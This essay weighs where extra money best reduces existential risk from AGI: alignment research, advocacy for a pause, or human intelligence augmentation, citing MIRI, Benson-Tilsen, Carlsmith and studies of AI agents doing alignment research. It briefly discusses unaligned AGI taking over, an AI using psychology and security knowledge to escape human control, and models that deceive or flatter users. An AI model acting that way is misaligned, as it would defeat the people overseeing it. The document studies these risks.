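# Human intelligence augmentation, an AI pause or alignment research: where extra money reduces existential risk most

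## Three uses of money against AI risk, and how to compare them

Many people who fund or do work on the dangers of artificial intelligence (AI) think an advanced AI system could end humanity, but they disagree about how to spend additional money. One established answer is technical research on making such systems safe. Some argue that extra money would do more if spent on pausing advanced AI research, or on biological research that could make people more intelligent.

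A donor with $1 million might want to reduce existential risk, the risk of human extinction or an equally permanent loss of humanity's prospects, as much as that sum allows. The risk considered here comes from artificial general intelligence (AGI), an AI system at least as capable as humans at nearly all intellectual work, including original research, though authors differ on the exact bar. The worry goes back at least to 1965, when the mathematician I. J. Good suggested that a sufficiently intelligent machine could raise its own intelligence, with each gain helping it find the next, until it far surpassed people (Yudkowsky, Salamon and colleagues, *Reducing Long-Term Catastrophic Risks from Artificial Intelligence*). If such a machine had the wrong goals, people might have no second chance to correct them.

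The first use is alignment research, which is work on making advanced AI systems reliably pursue what their makers or humanity intend. It differs from capabilities research, which makes AI systems more powerful whatever their aims. In his chapter *Artificial Intelligence as a Positive and Negative Factor in Global Risk* (2008), Eliezer Yudkowsky, one of the first people to work on alignment, described a suitable grant as one that pays for several years of full-time study by a brilliant but unproven young scientist who came to the problem unprompted.

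Advocacy for a pause is the political option. A pause is an enforced halt or slowdown of research towards AGI, in one country or by international agreement. A grant might pay the salaries of people who explain the danger to legislators and the public. Tsvi Benson-Tilsen, a former alignment researcher who now promotes work on human intelligence, describes that task in *HIA and X-risk part 2* as legwork "which we know how to do but takes a lot of work". (HIA stands for human intelligence amplification.)

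The donor's remaining option is human intelligence augmentation, which covers any method that raises living people's intelligence or the expected intelligence of future people. Strong augmentation means a gain of roughly 30 to 50 IQ points, enough to take an average person to genius or a genius to world class. Benson-Tilsen defines intelligence broadly, as the ability to solve problems where thinking is the bottleneck. He leaves out kindness and conscientiousness, and he concedes that in practice the word will mean IQ, because researchers can measure IQ fairly easily. He favours reprogenetics, biotechnology that lets parents make genomic choices for their future children. Grants for augmentation would go mostly to laboratories. Benson-Tilsen, who posts online as TsviBT, recommends grants for a 2026 round of the Survival and Flourishing Fund but does not make the final decisions. His post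 about the round, *SFF's HSEE grant round; human intelligence amplification projects I'd like to see* (TsviBT, 2026), lists reproductive epigenetics, chromosome engineering and microfluidics, alongside work on ethics and policy.

### The value of the next dollar

The donor's million would add to money each field already has, so the fields should be compared by the marginal value of funding (the good that the next sum does) rather than the average value (all the good a field has done divided by all it has spent). The two measures can rank a pair of fields in opposite orders. The table compares two imaginary fields, using invented figures. A basis point is one hundredth of a percentage point of existential risk.

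| | Field A | Field B |
|---|---|---|
| Spent so far | $200 million | $5 million |
| Risk removed so far | 200 basis points | 1 basis point |
| Average, per $1 million | 1 basis point | 0.2 basis points |
| Risk the next $10 million would remove | 1 basis point | 5 basis points |
| Marginal value, per $1 million | 0.1 basis points | 0.5 basis points |

Suppose field A has achieved two hundred times as much as field B in total, and five times as much per dollar. A donor should still give to field B if new money would only duplicate field A's best projects, which are already funded, but would pay for field B's first proper laboratory.

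Effective altruists, who try to find out where a given sum does the most good, often split marginal value into importance, tractability and neglectedness. Importance is the benefit from solving a given share of the problem. Tractability is the share of the problem that a given percentage increase in resources would solve, and neglectedness is the percentage by which an extra dollar increases those resources. Multiplied together, they give the benefit per extra dollar:

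(benefit ÷ % of problem solved) × (% of problem solved ÷ % more resources) × (% more resources ÷ extra dollar)

Suppose that a complete solution would remove 40 percentage points of risk in field A and 20 in field B. Solving each percent of the problem then removes 40 basis points of risk in A and 20 in B. The next $10 million raises A's resources by 5% and solves 0.025% of its problem, which reduces risk by 1 basis point. The same sum raises B's resources by 200% and solves 0.25% of its problem, which reduces risk by 5 basis points. Field B is half as important and a quarter as tractable, but forty times as neglected, so its marginal value is five times as high.

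A field with little funding isn't necessarily a good use of extra money, because there may be nothing useful to buy. Yudkowsky worried about this in alignment, writing that if the Gates Foundation offered a hundred million dollars for it, a thousand scientists would rewrite their grant proposals to look relevant, and the excess money would be more likely to produce "anti-science" than science. In the same passage he asked for considerably more funding than the field then had. These views are consistent, because the first few grants could be very valuable even if the hundredth was worse than useless. He was judging the field as it stood in 2006, when he drafted the chapter, so his view doesn't settle how well today's much larger field would use money.

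### One yardstick for three fields

The three uses have to be compared by the absolute reduction in existential risk per dollar, because measures that suit one field can mislead across fields. When Benson-Tilsen proposed augmentation as a cause in *New cause area* (2026), a commenter replied that a charity, the Lead Exposure Elimination Project, can raise IQ for less than $1 a point. If that figure is right, the charity may well be the best buy for anyone who wants IQ points. Benson-Tilsen answered that he mainly wants more exceptionally intelligent people, because he thinks humanity is short of good ideas. The charity's price per point doesn't show how many such people it would add or what they would do about AI.

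Percentages cause a subtler confusion, because a "10% reduction" in risk can be relative or absolute. The philosopher David Thorstad draws this distinction in *Mistakes in the moral mathematics of existential risk*, a critique of high estimates of the value of reducing such risk. A relative reduction by a fraction *f* turns a risk *r* into (1 − *f*)*r*, and an absolute reduction turns it into *r* − *f*. A 10% reduction of an 80% risk therefore leaves 72% if it is relative and 70% if it is absolute. The gap widens as the starting risk falls. A 10% reduction of a 10% risk leaves 9% if it is relative and 0% if it is absolute.

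A donor can rank the three fields correctly by using relative reductions for all of them, since the same starting risk multiplies every figure. Mixing relative reductions with absolute ones can produce the wrong ranking. Suppose the risk is 20%, an advocacy group expects to cut it by 10% in relative terms, and a laboratory with the same budget expects to cut it by 3 percentage points. The group's figure looks larger, but it amounts to only 2 percentage points.

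Absolute reductions do not simply add up, either. If two projects would each halve an 80% risk, the first to succeed removes 40 percentage points and the second removes 20. The value of a dollar spent in one field therefore depends on what happens in the others. Progress in one field can also make work in another more valuable. For example, a pause may be worth more if somebody uses the added time well.

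Every risk figure also needs a time period. If the risk in each unit of time is *r*ᵤ, the cumulative risk over *N* units is 1 − (1 − *r*ᵤ)ᴺ. If the risk were 20% per decade, a number invented for illustration, the cumulative risk over five decades would be about 67%. A pause that removed all the risk from one of those decades and changed nothing afterwards would lower the total to about 59%, a reduction of 8 percentage points. Over a long enough future, the reduction would shrink to almost nothing. A pause only postpones the danger from unaligned AGI, which is why an exit, a development that brings a lasting end to that danger, is important.

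Thorstad applies the same formula to a well-known calculation by the philosopher Nick Bostrom. Bostrom imagined humanity surviving on Earth for a billion years and valued a cut in existential risk of one millionth of one percentage point at a hundred million lives. Thorstad replies that even this tiny cut in cumulative risk over a billion years would require a very large cut in risk per century. The risk per century would have to be below two in a million, while many effective altruists currently put it above 10%.

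A donor therefore needs to estimate how many basis points of cumulative risk each million dollars would remove, over a single period long enough for all three kinds of work to take effect. Few claims in the debate take that form. Benson-Tilsen estimates that if faster augmentation led to an exit in 40 years instead of 50, existential risk would fall by "a percentage point or something". That is an absolute reduction of about 100 basis points, but the estimate doesn't include what it would cost.

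### From 2008 to 2026

Yudkowsky (2008) had already weighed all three options. He considered both AI and human enhancement at the start of his career and chose AI, mainly because he did not expect enhancement beyond the human range to arrive in time. In the extreme case, he argued, anyone able to scan a brain into a computer and upgrade it would already have more computing power, and probably better cognitive science, than building an AI requires. He compared the plan to enlarging a bird to the size of a 747 instead of building the aircraft from scratch. Modest gains did not interest him either, because if a technique cannot take anyone beyond the brightest people alive, it might work as well to recruit one of those people.

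He also thought it unwise to neglect alignment while waiting for augmented people to solve it, because that plan fails catastrophically if AI comes first. On a halt, he thought that a small group can speed up a good technology, but that slowing a dangerous one requires a majority and stopping it usually requires everybody. He was not certain about augmentation, and wrote that he might switch jobs if an easier and safer technique turned up.

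Around 2011 Wei Dai, a computer engineer, argued for the opposite order on the internet forum LessWrong, where participants discussed whether AI or intelligence amplification should come first. Dai thought humans were at best barely intelligent enough to build an unfriendly superintelligence. He reasoned that it would be surprising if exactly the same intelligence were enough to build a "Friendly AI", roughly what people now call aligned AI, since that is presumably harder. He suggested investing in cloning or embryo selection to produce many more geniuses, and trying to delay all significant AI projects until they grew up. His proposal combined augmentation with a pause. He also replied directly to Yudkowsky that if unfriendly AI is about as hard as augmentation and friendly AI is much harder, money spent on friendly AI could do harm by taking funds away from augmentation.

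Luke Muehlhauser, then head of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), where Yudkowsky worked, doubted Dai's threshold in a post of 27 September 2013, part of his series *AI Risk and Opportunity*. He guessed that people with IQs of 130 to 170 could work out friendly AI in 50 to 150 years if they tackled the right problems and were not racing against unfriendly AI. He thought rationality and philosophical skill were scarcer than IQ, and he was not confident that either improves predictably with IQ above about 140. He also feared that widespread augmentation would speed up AI along with science and the economy. None of the three men had much data, and each presented his view as provisional.

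Timing remained the main objection. In *Comment on 'We have to upgrade'* (2023), Carl Shulman granted that cognitive enhancement could help alignment if it were available at scale before AGI, but thought it probably would not be. Yudkowsky has meanwhile moved closer to Dai. The website of his 2025 book with Nate Soares, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, includes a call for funders and scientists to work on raising human intelligence, on a page headed *Enhancing Human Minds for the Alignment Problem*.

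Benson-Tilsen, who had called strong augmentation the only way forward for humanity in a 2024 overview of methods, reopened the argument in November 2025. *HIA and X-risk part 1* (tsvibt, 2025) took up a question others had asked him, whether augmentation would raise existential risk by producing more smart people to build AGI. The second part collected reasons to think that it might. On 1 March 2026 he took the case to effective altruists in *New cause area*, where a commenter asked whether an extra dollar would do more in augmentation than in alignment, or even whether donors should move existing dollars from one to the other. He replied that the marginal dollar is "much better spent" on a global ban on AGI research, on augmentation, or on both. He thinks more resources for alignment hardly help at present, a view he calls controversial. His decade or so in alignment research, much of it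 at MIRI, gives that opinion some weight, but it is one participant's judgement.

### Where the answers part

People who accept the same yardstick can still rank the three fields differently, because they make different assumptions about the following points.

- Timelines, meaning a person's probabilities for when AGI arrives, determine how likely children with raised intelligence are to grow up before it does.
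- Extra money speeds up alignment research only if funding limits progress, and does little if the field lacks ideas that very few people could supply.
- Augmentation is worth more the sooner a safe method exists and the further it takes people beyond today's most capable researchers.
- More intelligent people lower the risk if they strengthen alignment and restraint more than they strengthen capabilities research, and raise it if the balance goes the other way.
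- A pause helps in proportion to how well governments can enforce it, how long it lasts and whether an exit is ready when it ends.
- Each field's next dollar depends on how much money the field already has and on what projects still lack funding.

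## The case for funding human intelligence augmentation

People who would put the next dollar into augmentation doubt that today's researchers will learn in time how to make AGI safe, and they expect a pause to only delay the danger. Benson-Tilsen has made the case at greatest length. Its premises are roughly as follows.

1. Aligning an AGI is extremely hard, probably too hard for the people now working on it.
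2. Alignment research is short of rare insight far more than it is short of money.
3. A pause would leak, because some AGI research would continue in spite of it.
4. Humanity therefore needs an exit from the danger as well as a delay.
5. More capable human minds are the likeliest source of an exit.
6. Almost nobody funds augmentation, so an extra dollar there should go unusually far.

Only the claim about neglect bears directly on the next dollar. The others explain why augmentation would matter at all.

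### Why alignment might need smarter people

In *Why would making humans smarter help?*, part of the online supplement to *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, Yudkowsky and Soares argue that humans are nowhere near solving the alignment problem, though they do not think it is unsolvable. They also argue that a researcher who believes he has found a solution is probably wrong. They compare the field to alchemy, whose practitioners could not tell whether they had learned to make gold or only felt that they had. Humanity survived that mistake, but Yudkowsky and Soares don't expect it to survive a similar one about superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than any person.

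They oppose leaving the work to AI for much the same reason. They argue that an AI able to solve a problem that defeats the best human researchers would already be dangerous, and that nobody could check whether its proposals were safe. Augmented people would at least start with human brains and ordinary human motives.

To illustrate how hard he thinks alignment is, Benson-Tilsen asks how the ancient Greeks would have fared if they had had 15 years to reach the moon. The comparison doesn't show that he is right. The field's record is better evidence, though people interpret it differently. One participant in a LessWrong discussion didn't think that about ten years of agent foundations, the theory of how an ideal reasoning agent should think and decide, had clearly completed a tenth of the necessary work. The number of people working on alignment had grown about a hundredfold in that time,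 but their output hadn't impressed this participant either. They had come to doubt that even a century of work would be enough, and so put much more weight on raising human intelligence. Another participant thought the same decade had produced the beginnings of a science of intelligence.

A more definite argument supports the claim that insight is the scarce input. Most fields advance by trial and error, so researchers can learn from failures what theory doesn't tell them. Benson-Tilsen, writing as tsvibt, points out that nobody gets a second try at aligning an AGI if the first failure kills everyone, so whoever does it has to understand the system beforehand. People who only want to make AI more powerful can learn from every failed attempt until one succeeds. A shortage of good ideas therefore holds back safety more than capabilities, although critics dispute whether smarter people would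 help safety more on balance.

Yudkowsky and Soares's example of the insight they mean is Einstein, who worked out general relativity from slight evidence, decades before satellite clocks could have made it obvious. They hope that people one or two steps beyond Einstein or the mathematician John von Neumann would notice their own rationalising and stop expecting clever ideas to work when they don't. This depends more on judgement than on raw problem-solving, and nobody has tested whether higher intelligence brings such judgement. Muehlhauser's doubt from 2013, that rationality and philosophical skill are scarcer than IQ, applies strongly here. Benson-Tilsen's answer is to augment many people. Even if nobody knows how to raise wisdom or persistence directly, a large group of very intelligent people should include some who have those qualities by chance.

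*Overview of strong human intelligence amplification methods* aims for many people seven standard deviations above the mean in cognitive ability. About one person in a billion is six standard deviations above the mean, so roughly eight such people should be alive today. At seven, the figure is about one in a trillion, so probably nobody alive qualifies. With 15 IQ points to a standard deviation, the target is an IQ of 205, far beyond what any test can measure. Someone who would otherwise have scored 155 would need 50 extra points to reach it. If alignment needs people this capable, recruiting more of today's brightest graduates won't supply them.

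### What a pause is for

Benson-Tilsen calls an exit an "out", after the card player's term for a card that would turn a losing hand into a winning one. He has called a pause the top priority, but in *New cause area* he adds that humanity still needs an out in the long run. He compares the situation to a leaking boat: bailing keeps it afloat for now, but somebody also has to patch the hull before more leaks open.

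Governments can police some kinds of AGI research far more easily than others. Inspectors can find the data centres used for large training runs, which need a great deal of electricity and thousands of specialised chips that few companies can make or afford. They would struggle to find a small group working privately on new ideas about how machines might learn, using ordinary computers, or to prove that the group's mathematics was about AGI. Benson-Tilsen expects that a ban could stop some kinds of research but probably not others, though he thinks social pressure might slow even those.

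Small-scale research also weakens the limits on large training runs. Suppose a treaty bans runs above a certain size, and better methods halve the computing power needed for AGI every year. After ten years, a run about a thousandth of the original size would be enough, and that might be below the treaty's limit. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, by Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, proposes banning dangerous research as well as large runs, but concedes that new development methods could still weaken the agreement. The essay *A path to human autonomy* goes further and predicts that within 15 years better algorithms will very likely let anyone build a self-improving AI on a home computer. This is one writer's guess, and a ban that slowed research would push the date back.

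Even a small annual chance of a pause failing adds up. If a pause cut the chance of AGI arriving to a hypothetical 1% a year, the chance of it arriving within 50 years would still be about 40%. A permanent pause that completely prevented AGI would need no exit, and some people want such a pause. One commenter on MIRI (2024), the institute's mission and strategy update, would postpone superintelligence for at least a century and perhaps for ever. Anyone who thinks governments could enforce a pause like this has little need of augmentation as a defence against AI.

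Most supporters of a pause have some use for the time in mind. In 2024, MIRI said it wanted a halt until humanity understands AI much better, but it also foresaw that regulators might not be able to tell when it was safe to resume. Soares proposed pursuing human enhancement or whole-brain emulation (running a copy of a human brain on a computer) instead of building AGI from scratch. MIRI thought that route was far less risky and that officials would find it much easier to recognise success.

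Researchers could also use the time a pause provides to work on alignment. Rodriguez and Cox describe *AI 2040: Plan A*, a scenario by Daniel Kokotajlo and his colleagues in which the United States and China agree on a verified slowdown. Superintelligence arrives in 2040, after researchers have spent a cautious decade solving alignment. The need for a way to end a pause therefore favours augmentation only for people who think that present researchers would still fail, given ten or twenty unhurried years.

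Bringing an exit forward by a year can be worth as much as lengthening a pause by a year. If a watertight pause ends in year 20 and an exit arrives in year 30, ten dangerous years lie between them. Either change removes one of those years. If the years are equally risky, a donor should pay for whichever change costs less.

Waiting for an AI pause before starting work on augmentation could waste much of the pause. A commenter on MIRI's update made this point about uploading (emulating a particular person's brain). If the pause is short or fragile, trained researchers should be ready on its first day, whereas an indefinite pause would leave time to build the field from nothing. The same reasoning applies more strongly to reprogenetics, because the children also need time to grow up.

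### The exits augmented people might find

Yudkowsky and Soares want augmented people mainly to work out how to build an aligned superintelligence, not to compete with AI. In *Can we enhance humans so they keep pace with AI?*, another page of the supplement, they say augmented humans could not keep pace, and compare them to cyborg horses built with 1908 technology to race the Model T. They envision a large group of augmented researchers with years or decades to work and no rival project racing to finish first.

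If alignment proved too hard even for augmented people, Benson-Tilsen thinks they might still help by keeping a stronger ban on AGI in force, inventing further ways of raising intelligence, or improving society's judgement until almost nobody was willing to risk AGI. Better medicine and cheaper goods would also weaken a common argument for building it, although he guesses that this effect would be small, since many developers want money, power or status. People want an aligned AGI because they need more intelligence than they have, and they would need it less if they could raise their own.

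A stronger ban would be a way out only if it lasted, and material abundance would leave the other motives in place. Benson-Tilsen doesn't say how augmented people would bring any of this about, and he can't be expected to, since he argues that nobody has the ideas yet. But this means the premise rests on a general expectation that smarter people find better answers to hard questions, including questions of politics and persuasion, where it is less clear than in physics that intelligence has helped.

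### Neglect and the balance of the portfolio

Benson-Tilsen asks whether the reader would rather be the 3,000th person working on AI safety, the 300th on AI regulation or the 3rd on accelerating augmentation. The numbers are rhetorical, but they show how much neglect could matter. With these numbers, one more person would increase the augmentation workforce by 50%, the regulation workforce by about 0.33% and the AI safety workforce by about 0.033%. Augmentation would be about 1,500 times as neglected as AI safety. An extra person would still do more good in AI safety if a 1% increase in work there lowered risk by more than 1,500 times as much as a 1% increase in augmentation work.

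A count of two or three also depends on who is counted as part of the field. Benson-Tilsen himself notes that biobanks, reproductive medicine and stem cell biology are advancing without help from people worried about AI. These fields have large budgets and supply most of the science that reprogenetics needs. Hardly anybody funds the work of turning that science into strong augmentation, but a donor should check that the larger fields won't do this work anyway. The 2026 Survival and Flourishing Fund round that includes augmentation is also a sign that the field is less neglected than it was.

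He gives two reasons why donors have stayed away. One is taboo, which he thinks people overestimate. The other is the belief that AGI will come too soon for augmentation to matter. One advocate recalled raising the subject with more than five people close to the funders of AI-risk work, all of whom gave the second reason.

Benson-Tilsen argues that donors can judge correctly which field is more important and still divide their money badly. Suppose a hundred donors have $1 million each, and the best division is $90 million for alignment and $10 million for augmentation. If each donor decides that alignment is more important and gives it everything, augmentation receives nothing. The donors' mistake is not checking what the others had done, but Benson-Tilsen has some sympathy for them because nobody keeps a list of where all the money goes.

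This argument is about marginal value, so it holds only while augmentation is underfunded. In the example, the first few donors who notice the gap should give to augmentation, and once the field has its $10 million, the rest should go back to alignment. The argument also assumes that augmentation deserves a share of the money, which a donor who rejects the earlier premises needn't accept. One critic who replied to *New cause area* was more sceptical but reached similar practical advice. The critic called augmentation a highly indirect way to reduce AI risk and preferred to work on alignment and let a safe AI speed up the biology afterwards, but thought augmentation might deserve some money as a hedge.

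### Who holds the view, and how firmly

Support for augmentation grew at MIRI as hope in alignment research faded. The institute began an engineering-heavy line of research in 2017. In December 2020, Soares wrote that it had largely failed, meaning that he and Yudkowsky no longer had enough hope in it to make it their main work. In 2023, MIRI began prioritizing policy and communications over research. According to a footnote in its 2024 update, both men think humanity should not attempt alignment at its current level of ability. They think it should instead pursue cognitive enhancement, for example through uploading, and leave alignment to the smarter people who result.

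According to the same footnote, others at MIRI have different levels of hope in this plan, so it isn't the institute's official position. MIRI itself works on stopping AI. In a comment on MIRI's June 2024 newsletter, someone at the institute said that its main focus was making a halt more likely, and that its leaders no longer had enough hope in agent foundations research to keep supporting it themselves. In its fundraising post, MIRI (2025) describes plans to spread the warning about superintelligence and to work out how governments could halt its development. By August 2026, MIRI was saying on its website that human survival depends on delaying superintelligence for as long as necessary.

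In the *If Anyone Builds It* supplement, Yudkowsky and Soares are very uncertain whether augmentation would work in practice, but more confident that it deserves much more money than it gets. They think it is the most promising of the things humanity might do after shutting down AI development, though they want several others funded too. They are not experts in the biology, and they base their view that augmentation is possible on conversations with biotechnology researchers.

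After leaving MIRI, Benson-Tilsen co-founded the Berkeley Genomics Project, which promotes reprogenetics, and he regrets not having started on it a decade ago. He thinks augmentation would lower existential risk on balance, but he isn't certain. The first reason he gives is that Yudkowsky, whom he regards as the best thinker on the subject, says it would, so the two men's opinions are not independent evidence.

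In *We have to Upgrade*, posted on LessWrong in March 2023, the entrepreneur Jed McCaleb argued that AGI seems inevitable, that people will lose control soon after it arrives, and that aligning it looks very hard. He added that humans are not wise enough to handle such power even if they kept control of it. He concluded that no future is good for people unless they become superintelligent themselves, probably through brain-computer interfaces, which link the brain directly to a machine. He guessed that the upgrade would take about 15 years, with very wide error bars, and that humans would stay in control for about six. On these estimates, people would lose control about nine years before the upgrade was ready, unless the upgrade was sped up or the loss of control delayed. Trent McConaghy, in The Jim Rutt Show's *Transcript of EP 222*, also proposes accelerating brain-computer interfaces as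 an answer to superintelligence, which he places perhaps three to ten years away.

McCaleb wants upgraded humans to remain in charge alongside AI, a much harder goal than producing better alignment researchers. Shulman argued in the reply mentioned earlier that the enhancements on offer would let people keep up with AGI for a few weeks or months at most. Any benefit would have to come from better decisions at the start, such as aligning the first AGI properly.

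Another reply came from someone who had moved the other way, from human intelligence enhancement to AI safety. They began a neuroscience PhD with the aim of enhancing intelligence when AGI seemed 80 to 100 years away. They left for machine learning, and then AI safety, because academics strongly resisted enhancing healthy people and AGI began to look much closer. They agreed with McCaleb that people need to become more intelligent, but thought this would require delaying AGI by about 20 years. They also judged that extra effort would lengthen the delay more easily than it would shorten the research, so their answer to the donor's question favours a pause.

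### What the case depends on

Advocates of augmentation mostly agree that stopping AI comes first. Yudkowsky and Soares write that making people smarter than Einstein is not a plan for surviving 2028 or 2032, and that it can't work as a plan during a race to build superintelligence. They ask people who dislike augmentation to help shut down frontier AI development anyway and argue about augmentation later. In the Doom Debates podcast episode *Former MIRI Researcher Solving AI Alignment by Engineering Smarter Human Babies* (2025), Benson-Tilsen argued that AGI development should stop and should carry the same stigma as gain-of-function research, which can make viruses more dangerous in order to study them.

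A donor could think a pause is the most important goal and still give the next dollar to augmentation, if the campaign for a pause was held back more by lawmakers' reluctance to act than by a lack of money. In 2024, one commenter told MIRI it was not obvious that extra effort should go to promoting a halt rather than to working on uploading. Another replied that serious enhancement was many decades away, while extremely dangerous AI was only a few years away. Neither estimated what a given sum would achieve.

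The case for augmentation doesn't require that alignment be impossible, that augmented people match an AI in speed or power, or that AGI be a century away. Benson-Tilsen concedes that reprogenetics is almost useless if AGI arrives within 15 years, but he thinks nobody should be very confident that it will. In his view, a fair chance that AGI takes several decades leaves enough scenarios in which augmentation arrives in time.

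Tractable alignment would weaken the case for augmentation far more. If today's researchers could solve alignment in ten years with more funding, their work would offer a way out of the danger before any child conceived now had finished school. A safe AGI could then take over the biological research. The case is somewhat stronger if alignment is hard but not hopeless. If it takes 50 to 150 years, as Muehlhauser guesses, a generation of stronger researchers arriving after 30 or 40 years could still shorten the work.

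Advocates also disagree about why there would be enough time for augmentation to work. Yudkowsky and Soares count on a shutdown, so in their view funding augmentation helps only if governments act. Benson-Tilsen also wants a ban, but he thinks AGI may take longer than most of his colleagues expect, which gives augmentation some value even without one. A donor who expects AGI soon and doubts that a pause will happen has little reason to fund reprogenetics, even if they accept every other premise.

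## The case for funding alignment research, and what limits that research

A donor who expects AGI soon has a reason to fund alignment research, because AGI may arrive before any augmented child grows up. A child born in 2028 would turn 20 in 2048, and few people do important research before that age. If AGI came in 2036, when the child was eight, a researcher who joined the field in 2028 would already have worked on alignment for eight years.

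Alignment researchers can also work directly on the systems that companies are building. If they find a better training method, a developer can try it on its next model. Augmentation is a much less direct way to lower AI risk, because the biology has to work, and some of the resulting children have to go into alignment research and succeed at it, before a developer has anything new to try.

Transformer's *No, alignment isn't solved* quotes AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt, who calls existential risk from misaligned AI "very elastic to how much people try". He thinks political will for international coordination, together with heavy investment in safety work, could bring that risk down to 7%. His estimate assumes both, so a donor can't infer from it how much the investment alone would achieve.

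Joe Carlsmith and Jan Leike have made the case for alignment research in particular detail. Carlsmith is a philosopher and former senior advisor at Open Philanthropy, a large funder of AI safety work. He has since moved to Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, where Leike works on alignment. Both know the work at first hand, but their employer benefits if people believe that companies can make AI safe while they develop it.

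### Handing the research to AI

AI systems could do some of the alignment research. *Can we safely automate alignment research?*, a 2025 essay by the philosopher Joe Carlsmith, describes two feedback loops. AI systems speed up capabilities research in one and safety research in the other. If only the capabilities loop takes off, a few human researchers will have to keep up with a much larger and faster AI workforce. A long pause would help them, but Carlsmith doubts that the world will manage one. He therefore wants people to use advanced AI for safety work as soon as it can help, an approach he calls "AI for AI safety".

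His target is an AI that can safely do every intellectual task in alignment research at least as well as the top human experts. He calls it an "alignment MVP", adapting a term from Leike. A minimum viable product (MVP) is the simplest version of a product that does its job. He argues for this target in three steps.

1. An aligned superintelligence would itself meet this standard, so reaching the standard can't be harder than building an aligned superintelligence.
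2. It is probably much easier, because a far weaker system would also meet the standard.
3. Once people have such a system, they can run many fast copies of it on whatever part of the problem remains.

The first step is sound, so the difficulty of aligning a superintelligence doesn't by itself refute the plan, because people need only align an AI about as capable as a good researcher. The argument doesn't show that they can do this, though. Carlsmith concedes that they might fail, and that expert-level AI research might not be enough to align a superintelligence. In either case he would consider enhancing human researchers, or never building superintelligence.

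He asks people who would go straight to enhancement why enhanced humans could solve alignment if a huge number of fast AI researchers, each as good as the best living expert, couldn't. Yudkowsky and Soares could reply that people smarter than von Neumann might have ideas that no amount of expert-level work would produce. That reply works only if alignment research needs such ideas, rather than just more expert-level work.

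AI systems already do part of alignment research. Leike's *Alignment is not solved* reported in January 2026 that Claude was writing almost all of his team's research code, running its standard experiments with little help and doing most of the transcript reading. In an informal poll, Anthropic's alignment managers said they would give up 10 to 25% of their staff to keep their AI assistants. By their estimate, the tools of late 2025 were very useful but fell far short of replacing the team.

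### Align AI first, then augment

The critic who replied to *New cause area* wanted to align AI first and then use it to speed up the biology. A donor who agrees loses very little by waiting, since augmentation would still come, perhaps sooner and more safely than if laboratories worked on it without aligned AI.

But by then, people would no longer need augmentation to protect them from unaligned AGI. So the argument supports waiting only if alignment is likely to succeed without augmented researchers. If alignment fails because today's researchers weren't capable enough, there may be no later chance to augment anyone.

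Carlsmith also considers using AI to speed up human enhancement before anyone has solved alignment. He is most interested in whole-brain emulation, because emulated researchers could run fast and be copied. Biologically enhanced researchers would take a long time to produce and would still think at human speed. He shares Yudkowsky and Soares's hope that enhanced humans of either kind would start with human values.

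An AI that works only on biology might also be safer than one that works on alignment. Alignment research requires an AI to think about human psychology, game theory and computer security, which would all help an AI trying to escape human control. Carlsmith agrees but thinks the difference is small, because today's leading systems have already learned about these subjects from internet text. He supports careful work on enhancement but thinks it unwise to rely on it, because nearly every version would require developers to hold back AI for a long time.

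### What the research is short of

*Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher* (Wen, Qiu et al.) states that alignment research has far more promising directions than people to pursue them. If so, more researchers would speed it up, and AI systems that can do research might speed it up enormously. This contradicts Benson-Tilsen's view that more resources for alignment hardly help at present.

Their study, which Anthropic announced in April 2026 in *Automated Alignment Researchers*, set AI agents to work on a small version of the problem of supervising a system more capable than its supervisor. (An agent is an AI program that carries out a long task by itself.) A weak model labels examples, some of them wrongly, and a stronger model learns from those labels. The agents had to find training methods that brought out the stronger model's full ability in spite of the errors. The measure of success is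 the performance gap recovered, or PGR:

PGR = (strong model's score − weak model's score) ÷ (strong model's score with correct labels − weak model's score)

If the weak model scores 60% and the strong model would score 80% with correct labels, a method that gets the strong model to 75% has a PGR of 0.75. Two of the researchers spent seven days tuning four existing methods and reached a PGR of 0.23. Nine Claude agents working in parallel reached 0.97 within five days. Their work took 800 agent-hours and cost about $18,000.

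The comparison somewhat favours the agents, because the humans were tuning older methods while the agents could invent new ones. One of the agents' best methods worked on new mathematics and coding problems, but another worked only on mathematics. When Wen and colleagues tried a third method on a full-scale Claude model, the score improved by half a point, which could have been chance. They suspect that they adapted the method badly.

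Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026), in *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, tested agents on problems closer to everyday alignment work. These were ten known failures, including deception, sycophancy (giving in to a user's false belief) and jailbreaks (complying with a disguised harmful request). Five agents worked together on each failure for up to 48 hours. An agent would read the literature, propose a method and use it to train a small AI model for about half an hour. A separate program then scored the model on three to five tests of that failure.

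On each test, the score was the share of the possible improvement that the method achieved:

share of gap closed = (new score − original score) ÷ (perfect score − original score)

Chen and colleagues combined the test results with a geometric mean, which multiplies the shares together before taking a root, so a method that closed 80% of the gap on two tests and none on a third scored zero. They rejected any method that clearly damaged the model's general knowledge, arithmetic or ability to follow instructions. They also barred the agents from training the model on a stronger model's answers.

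The agents made progress on all ten failures. Their best methods also improved results on a test the agents had never seen, and selected methods still worked on models up to 4.7 times as large. An auditing program designed simulated conversations to provoke bad behaviour, and the new models did better in them than the originals on almost every failure.

For comparison, 28 human researchers with an average of two and a half years in AI safety proposed 30 ideas, which covered seven of the ten failures. Each person had up to eight hours. The agents' best method beat the best human idea on all seven, after 6.4 hours on average. According to Anthropic, the agents closed 85% of the gap on deception and the humans closed 20%.

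However, the humans couldn't test or revise their ideas, while the agents' result was the best of roughly 150 scored attempts, some of which will have scored well by luck. Chen and colleagues therefore see the result as support for a division of labour rather than as a direct contest. People would choose the tests, agents would search for promising methods, and people would then refine those methods.

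The difference in cost strengthens the case for this division. Wen and colleagues' agents cost about $22 an hour, including computing, so $1 million would buy about 45,000 agent-hours. At the $150 an hour that Chen and colleagues paid their human participants, the same sum would buy about 6,700 hours of human work, or a little over three years for one person. Wen and colleagues conclude that the field's main shortage is shifting from people who can propose and run experiments to good tests for agents to work on. A donor who accepts this might pay people to design such tests rather than to run routine experiments.

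### When more researchers don't help

Soares argues that alignment researchers don't "stack". If solving alignment requires an idea that only a handful of people could have, a hundred competent researchers can't replace one of those people. The same would apply to a hundred thousand competent AI agents.

A simple model shows how far apart the two sides are. If a share *h* of the present work needs rare human judgement and AI does the rest *s* times as fast, the whole project speeds up by a factor of 1 ÷ (*h* + (1 − *h*) ÷ *s*).

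| Share of work that needs rare judgement | AI does the rest 10 times as fast | AI does the rest 100 times as fast |
|---|---|---|
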